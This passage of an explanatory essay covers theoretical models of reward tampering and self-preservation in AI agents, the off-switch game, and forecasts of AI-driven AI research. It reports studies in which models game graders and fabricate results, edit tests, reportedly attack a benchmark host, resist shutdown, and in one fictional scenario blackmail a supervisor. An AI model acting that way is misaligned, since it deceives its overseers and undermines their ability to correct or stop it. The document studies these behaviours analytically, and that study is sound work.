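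Ring and Orseau had considered death too, in a second model where the world can rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. An intact agent can use the box to get the maximum reward forever, so it only has to stay intact. The best reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The risk of death that concerned Hutter therefore gives this agent a reason to protect itself, but doesn't stop it from using the box. Ring and Orseau call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and this argument covers only a special case.

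### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world and can overheat or lose power. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make the same criticism of traditional models of rational action. *The Problem with AIXI* praises AIXI as productive exploratory engineering but objects to the barrier between the agent's thinking and its world.

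This matters much more for the prediction about survival than for the one about reward. AIXI's possible worlds can include a wire that carries its reward, so it can learn that tampering with the wire increases the reward. But its calculations assume that it will go on choosing actions in the same way, whatever happens to the computer. To get a survival agent, Ring and Orseau had to put the agent's code into the world, and even then an infinitely fast device outside the world ran the code.

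The best agent in the idealised setting, where agents have no bodies, may not be the best, or even a good one, once it has a body. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe another result by Orseau and Ring, in which the world can modify the agent's memory. In some of these situations, a very simple agent that acts at random can outperform the most intelligent agent that doesn't act at random.

Wyeth and Hutter review several attempts to repair AIXI. One version can reason about worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but it still needs unlimited computing power. Another predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that this version can fail to learn even a world that copies each action back to the agent, if someone chooses the actions to confuse it. They don't know whether the agent would choose such actions itself.

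### Caring about the world instead of the signal

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of the world from its observations, then scores outcomes by the state of the world inferred from that model. Hibbard's example is his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is glad that they are content. Watching a film about happy dogs would change what he sees but not what he believes about his own dogs. Similarly, an agent that scores outcomes by how the dogs are doing in its world model would gain nothing from using the box to show itself pictures of them.

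Designers would have to describe in advance what the agent should care about, and the agent would have to find something in its learned model that fits the description. If it found nothing, the method would fail. Hibbard demonstrated the method with two examples rather than a general proof. Later, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that scoring the state of the world does not guarantee safety. The reward signal is part of the world even after the agent alters it, so an agent that scores the world by that signal will still tamper with the signal.

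Daniel Dewey worried that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. As a remedy, he proposed an agent he called a value learner, which starts out unsure what its designers want. *Value learning*, an entry on the website LessWrong, describes this agent as weighing many possible sets of preferences by their probability. Taking over the reward button would not help the agent, provided it understood that its own button presses are not evidence of what people want. Its designers must therefore specify what counts as evidence about their preferences, which may be as hard as specifying the preferences.

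### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is uncertain about human preferences would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to its human overseer is uncertain. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a perfect overseer, who would allow the action only when it is good, is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average, so the robot should defer.

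Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e. The overseer then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.8 × e = 0.6 − 1.4e

This falls to zero when e is about 0.43. If the overseer makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is inconvenient but safe. The result is more worrying when the robot is more confident in its action.

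| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% | Acts without permission |
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% | Acts without permission |

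The robot therefore accepts an off switch if it is unsure whether its action is good, treats the overseer's decision as evidence, and expects the overseer to make few enough mistakes. This holds only if the overseer's decision is connected to the action's value. If lightning had a 50% chance of disabling a robot that was 90% confident its action was good, waiting for the lightning would be worth 0.35, half the 0.7 expected from acting at once, so the robot would rather act at once.

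Treating every mistake as equally likely is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a moderate setting in their formula, the overseer allows the good action 73% of the time and blocks the bad one 88% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 0.34 in the 60% case, so it is still better than not deferring. But deferring can be wrong. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

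The result depends on several other assumptions. The robot must be trying to do what is good for the overseer, which is much of what designers don't know how to ensure. The game happens only once, and the robot loses nothing by waiting. At 99% confidence, deferring gains only 0.02, so even a small loss from delay would lead the robot to act without permission. The overseer's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and decide for itself.

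According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain may ignore a fallible overseer, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

Robots of this kind need to be uncertain about human preferences, but not every machine that accepts shutdown does. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a different design by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so the agents had no reason to prevent shutdown. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this design sacrifices performance, because an agent indifferent to the length of its run will often choose a short one even when it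 could achieve far more in a longer one.

### How trained models treat their tests

Researchers can now compare trained AI systems with Ring and Orseau's predictions. Engineers train language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model so that it produces more outputs like those that scored well. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

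*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Each model could run code and edit files, and the instructions did not mention cheating. In one task, the model had to search a large log file for certain records, which took about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

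The rate of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same basic design and initial training as R1-Zero but whose later training relied less on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This supports the prediction that rewarding a system encourages it to exploit the reward, but the two models also differed in other parts of their later training.

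Making the shortcuts harder to use cut the overall rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88%, without reducing success at the tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Ring and Orseau's formula is consistent with this result, because an agent that gets little reward from honest work needs less confidence in the box before using it. But many simpler theories also predict that cheating is more tempting when honest work is hard.

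Rates in other tests have been much higher. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that models changed tests and scoring code to raise their scores. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, quotes METR's figures from an experiment that varied the model's instructions. The model hacked in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

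Rogero also describes cyberattacks that OpenAI models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. The models were apparently trying to cheat on tests. Dewey had predicted similar behaviour, in which agents would seek out and alter the parts of the world that produce their rewards.

The idealised agents therefore predicted the kind of behaviour better than its frequency. A reward maximiser that was sure of the box would use it every time, while trained models often do the task as intended even when a shortcut is available. More capable models aren't reliably closer to the idealised agents either. Rogero cites two studies that found more reward hacking in more capable models, though each had an exception for one company's models, and a third study that found less.

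### How trained models respond to shutdown

Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, the researchers warned the models that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

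An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and none resisted. There was also no resistance when the researchers said the models would be erased and replaced with a more capable system.

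That last result counts against the survival prediction, since an agent trying to preserve its code should resist more strongly when it learns that someone will erase it. The result fits the off-switch game better. A shutdown without a stated reason, like one caused by lightning, gives the model little evidence that continuing would be bad, while a stated reason shows that someone has a purpose in stopping it. But the models may just have followed clearer instructions. To test which account is right, an experimenter could keep the instructions the same and change how reliable the overseer seems. The game predicts more resistance to an overseer who often makes mistakes.

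A 2025 experiment with Anthropic's Claude 4 looked more like self-preservation. The model read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that these experiments do not show that future systems would do so when continuing would cause a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism, although nobody could safely test this with a real catastrophe.

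### Do trained networks pursue reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but the AI researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that a trained network might not. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* draws the same distinction between a signal that shapes a network and a goal that the network plans towards. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee may learn to plan towards having coffee on the table, or just learn a habit of fetching it. Training won't strengthen reward tampering if the robot never does it during training.

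An episode in Rogero's review supports this. When OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, the scoring system happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept bringing them up. An agent that pursued reward would have mentioned goblins only when it expected that to raise its score, but these models seem to have acquired a habit.

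A finding from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced these effects. If the model had learned only to pursue reward, this should have made little difference, because hacking earned the same reward either way.

The idealised predictions can still be useful despite Turner's objection. Training also strengthens successful cheating, so a network can learn to cheat without having reward as its goal. If working out what the grader will reward leads to higher scores, training will strengthen that too, and may eventually produce a network that pursues reward. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, that looked for this in o3. The researchers gave o3 different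 beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward, then checked which it followed when the two conflicted. It strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training went on.

A related argument assumes only that the network has learned some reward function that fits its training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose work Thorstad discusses, treat every reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training as equally likely. For each reward function that favours shutting down in a new situation, many counterparts favour staying on. If there are nine for each, the agent has about a 10% chance of choosing shutdown. Thorstad objects that training also shapes how a network behaves in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, however many other things they could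 do with it.

The objection is persuasive, because modern networks do apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though not always correctly. It also shows why these predictions are harder to correct than Tsiolkovsky's. He could put gravity back into his model because he knew from mechanics how it would change the result. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a network learns from its rewards, so they have to measure how far each trained system departs from the ideal agent.

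## Modelling a capability that speeds up its own development: automated AI research

An AI system that can do AI research can help build its successor, which can then do the same work better. A working fusion reactor, by contrast, would do little to help engineers design the next one. With this feedback, AI progress might keep accelerating, or it might slow down as the remaining improvements get harder to find. A short equation can show what the outcome depends on.

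### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of a company's AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work. Let L be the research effort that goes into improving the software. Then:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones. If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

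While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, L rises with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing L with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement then speeds up the next one if λ is larger than β, and slows it down if λ is smaller. Modellers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

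The table sets β to 1, so that each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 122 | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 3.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

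Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r at 1.2, the software becomes about a thousand times better in just under three years and infinitely good in just under four. The equation must fail before then, because any chip can do only a limited amount of computation. With r at 0.8, the same thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

Whether r is above or below 1 makes a huge difference in the long run but much less at first. The first three doublings together take 2.6 times as long as the first alone if r is 1.2, and 3.5 times as long if r is 0.8. Someone watching the early stages could easily mistake one case for the other.

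### Estimating r from the past

Modellers estimate r from periods when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, this means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. For example, if research effort in a field doubled every three years and the efficiency of its software doubled every two, r would be 1.5.

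Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research institute Forethought in 2025, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Ten doublings take about a hundred times as long when r is 0.4 as when it is 3.6.

The range is wide partly because research effort is hard to measure. Counting published authors leaves out engineers, failed projects and secret work. The estimates also measure efficiency, but better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, which would raise r by an amount nobody has measured.

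METR has collected some direct evidence on the cost of progress, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimates that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time goes into ideas that fail. But this estimate is an average, while r depends on how quickly the cost of each gain rises as the record falls.

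### Adding a computing bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and many tests require training a model on expensive chips. A company could have a million AI researchers waiting for the same computers. Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula that combines two inputs. With equal weights on computing power, K, and research labour, L, it is:

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

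The substitution parameter, ρ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are essential. With today's K, L and output set to 1 and K held there, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). This limit is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 (2^5) when ρ is −0.2.

| Research labour compared with today | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
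| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 |

Setting ρ to −1 almost rules out an explosion driven by software alone, while setting it to −0.2 leaves plenty of room for one, though both look like modest technical choices. Nobody has measured ρ for AI research with a thousand times today's labour, because no company has had that much.

The bottleneck also raises the value of r needed for acceleration. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labour alone raises output by only about half a percent, so r would have to be above 2 rather than 1 for the feedback to accelerate at the start. Extra labour then has less and less effect as computing becomes scarcer relative to labour. Even with r at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, acceleration would end once AI labour had grown 2.6-fold if ρ is −1, or about 120-fold if ρ is −0.2.

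More efficient software gets around the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also move to problems that need more thinking and fewer experiments. A modeller who keeps K fixed and ignores both possibilities is too pessimistic, though nobody knows by how much. But the past estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing too. If modellers credit all the progress in those years to researchers, they will expect too much from adding labour alone.

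### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve their own software very quickly without needing more chips. Davidson and Houlden's model starts when AI can do all AI research. Its three inputs are how much faster progress becomes at that moment (they used a range of 2 to 32 times), the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. They also made r fall as the software approached its limits, which removes the infinity.

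Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These results lie between the view that the feedback will die out and the view that it will continue almost without limit. They acknowledged that their estimates rely heavily on guesswork.

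### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might become superhuman and take over its own development. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks. The group also published the model behind the scenario's dates, which predicted when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

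One version of the model used METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025, the best AI systems had an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 15 minutes. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizon until it reached the level they each thought a superhuman coder would need. One of them chose a month and a half, and another chose ten years.

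Later in 2025, a computational physicist checked the code and found serious problems with the shape of the curve. The forecasters had given roughly 40% of their probability to ordinary exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months, and about as much to a curve that looks similar at first but where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Time since the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
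|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | about five working years |
| 3 years 9 months | 256 hours | infinite |

The second curve behaves like the feedback equation with r above 1. The doubling times add up to 45 months (4.5 months divided by 0.1), after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, so even an AI that could manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. In the full simulation, reducing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still gave a most likely arrival date in 2026.

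The forecasters had given many of their parameters a range, but not the 10%, one of the most influential numbers in the model. They had also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes. More broadly, the physicist complained that the graphs and simulations made the forecast look like rigorous research when little evidence supported its structure, and that readers were basing decisions about their lives on a toy model.

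The criticism of the curve was right. A year of data could not distinguish 1.6 hours from 1.9, so the forecasters' choice of curve determined the answer. The objection about life decisions is only partly right, because someone choosing a career or saving for retirement has to assume something about the future, with or without a model. A plan that works for a wide range of dates is safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives similar advice about AI in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejecting both plans that might run out of time and plans that fail if the crucial events come after 2027.

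Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared and agreed with parts of it. In an updated model, he replaced the fixed 10% with a range. He also agreed to drop the argument that the faster curve was supported by companies now releasing models sooner after training them. The physicist had pointed out that shorter delays bunch releases together, which makes recent progress look faster than it was.

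### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with a more detailed one, the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers, and the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then tracks how coding automation speeds up research and how quickly AI improves at *research taste*, the group's term for skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Finally, it simulates what happens once AI can do all of the research.

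In that last stage, progress can keep accelerating without more computing power only if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. This is the condition r > 1 in another form. The group ran the model many times with different parameters. In some runs, AI went from replacing the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stopped until more chips arrived.

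With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for fully automated coding was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, with a 10% chance that it would happen by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2085. He put the chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding at 30%, compared with 26% in the model.

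The new model's dates were three to five years later than the old one's, mostly because it modelled the automation of research differently, and less because of new evidence about AI. The group acknowledged this, and also that many of the parameters were intuitive guesses. It defended the approach by arguing that building a model exposes assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, and that extrapolating trends has usually worked better than intuition alone.

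This is a good reason to publish a model but not to trust its dates. If a rebuilt model gives a date several years later, that is evidence that the first date was less certain than it looked. The dates soon moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

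The group later accepted more of the physicist's argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would be long enough to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

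### METR's findings and the new forecasts

In November 2026 METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on this estimate AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

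Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrived at 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

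They checked the date with several simple extrapolations and with their full model.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Each point of benchmark progress keeps adding more to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
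| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because, as Orzack and Sober pointed out, models that share a mistake can agree and still be wrong. Most of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, and most assume that a trend that began about a year ago will continue. If the trend has a temporary cause, nearly all of the dates are too early.

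The last row has a further weakness. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 and discarded the rest. This is a sensible way to learn from data if the model's structure is right. But if the observation was very unlikely under the model, the remaining runs have extreme parameters, and the real explanation may be something the model leaves out. In most of the runs they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became later.

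### How much research labour does AI supply?

Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If the rate of progress is proportional to research output, and computing power stays on its usual trend, we can use the bottleneck formula to compare this figure with the observed speed-up.

| Substitution parameter | Labour needed for a 1.7-fold speed-up | Speed-up from 12 times the labour |
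|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.7 times | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 3.1 times | 3.0 |

A 12-fold increase in labour fits a 1.7-fold speed-up fairly well if the bottleneck is severe. If it is mild, the staff must be overestimating how much AI helps them. The observed speed-up alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right. The difference matters for future progress because a severe bottleneck would cap the speed-up at 2 even with unlimited labour, while a mild one would cap it at 32. Progress would therefore already be close to its ceiling if the bottleneck is severe.

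In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks the staff are exaggerating. In a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if AI made researchers just seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts the staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. On the same assumptions, that implies AI makes them only 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

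The polls are weak evidence, as METR itself said. But OpenAI asked its researchers to compare its best AI with the older GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than the survey implies.

Measurements of real work also suggest that AI replaces less labour than benchmarks imply. In METR's NanoGPT test, which The Decoder describes, six models could each spend up to $10,000 on improving the record. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, and human work was cheaper than AI on any budget above $3,300. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the test is weak evidence about the systems Anthropic was using in October.

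Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses more recent data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the tasks AI could complete in real research were much shorter than METR's benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI's figures also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those two sources projected. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark, so L in the feedback equation may be rising more slowly than a benchmark curve suggests. However, Naam used little data from Anthropic, because the company had not published comparable figures.

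### Was it AI, or more computing?

METR was confident that faster growth in its training runs had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli points out that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which is K in the bottleneck formula. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its usual trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic had done that, other causes would need to explain a speed-up of about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

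Outsiders cannot check whether it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR reported seeing no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. This evidence would do the most to narrow the range for ρ.

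The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the scores, and is 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, that is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year.

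A one-off improvement could also look like feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic had no such jump that year but had one of similar size in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same advance later. If so, c in the feedback equation rose once, and we shouldn't expect it to keep rising. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's answer that a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, OpenAI's faster progress also lasted, so persistence alone does not distinguish feedback from a one-off improvement.

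### The sudden fall in OpenAI's prediction errors

In November 2026 OpenAI published another kind of evidence. Before engineers train a model to follow instructions or solve problems, they *pretrain* it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the prediction error, called *log-perplexity*, of its models since 2022 on text they had not seen in training. The error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

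*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Prediction error reflects both software quality and the computing power used to train the software, so a steeper line could mean faster growth in A, bigger training runs, or both. The steeper line therefore doesn't show that AI made research seven times as productive. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

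gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had not been able to exploit before. If so, the steep line is partly a catch-up and should flatten once the backlog is gone. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports part of this account, observing that prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this himself.

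The flat part of the curve is also misleading because prediction error takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) makes this general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, mostly through training after pretraining, so someone who estimated r from prediction error alone would have found almost no progress in those years.

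### Why a faster pace does not give r

None of these observations measures r. In the feedback equation, progress speeds up whenever L rises, whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. If computing power is then held constant, the speed-up fades when r is 0.8 and grows when r is 1.2. METR's figures don't show which is happening, because they cover only about one year of faster progress at a company that was also buying more chips.

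Forecasts for the next few years still depend heavily on what people assume about r. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who thinks Anthropic's pace jumped only once can accept every number in METR's report and still expect superintelligence to take much longer.

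Tadepalli also questions whether AI that is superhuman at AI research would surpass human experts in other fields, a step that the feedback equation leaves out. The AI may still need data from those fields, which companies would have to collect, and faster research would not necessarily help. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who expects a lack of such data to stall progress. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have established it.

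Mowshowitz's view is between Tadepalli's and the AI Futures Project's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

### How much detail the evidence can support

The November forecasts test whether the extra detail in the AI Futures Model was worth having. The simplest version, which extends the recent improvement in research taste, gives July or September 2027, while the full version gives February 2027. METR's report moved Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027, so that single new input made several times as much difference as all the extra detail.

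A parameter is worth adding if data can narrow its range, or if the conclusion changes within the range that remains. The second reason justifies including a computing bottleneck even though nobody can yet measure it, because the result is very different at −1 and −0.2. But a modeller who includes such a parameter has to show the results for both values. Choosing one value and reporting a date to the nearest month, as *AI 2027* did with the 10% in its original model, hides the most important uncertainty.

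Extra stages can also make a model harder to correct. Lifland and colleagues tried different parameters and structures to find out why their model had failed to anticipate the 1.7-fold speed-up, but could not reach a firm conclusion. The model has so many uncertain parts that several different corrections could explain the speed-up. The short equation has fewer parts that could be wrong, and each corresponds to something a company could measure, such as how much labour AI replaces or how much computing goes into experiments.

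The detailed model had a clear advantage over an informal forecast because its error could be seen and measured. It had assigned a probability of less than 4% to what METR then reported. Many people who had expected "fast progress" or "slow progress" could have claimed that the same report proved them right.

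## When engineering details decide the outcome: molecular manufacturing

A sketch of a future machine can get the physics right and still be badly wrong about how soon anyone can build it, what it will cost and how well it will work. Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the first nuclear-powered submarine, complained about such sketches in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953). He distinguished academic reactors, which existed only on paper, from practical reactors, which engineers were already building.

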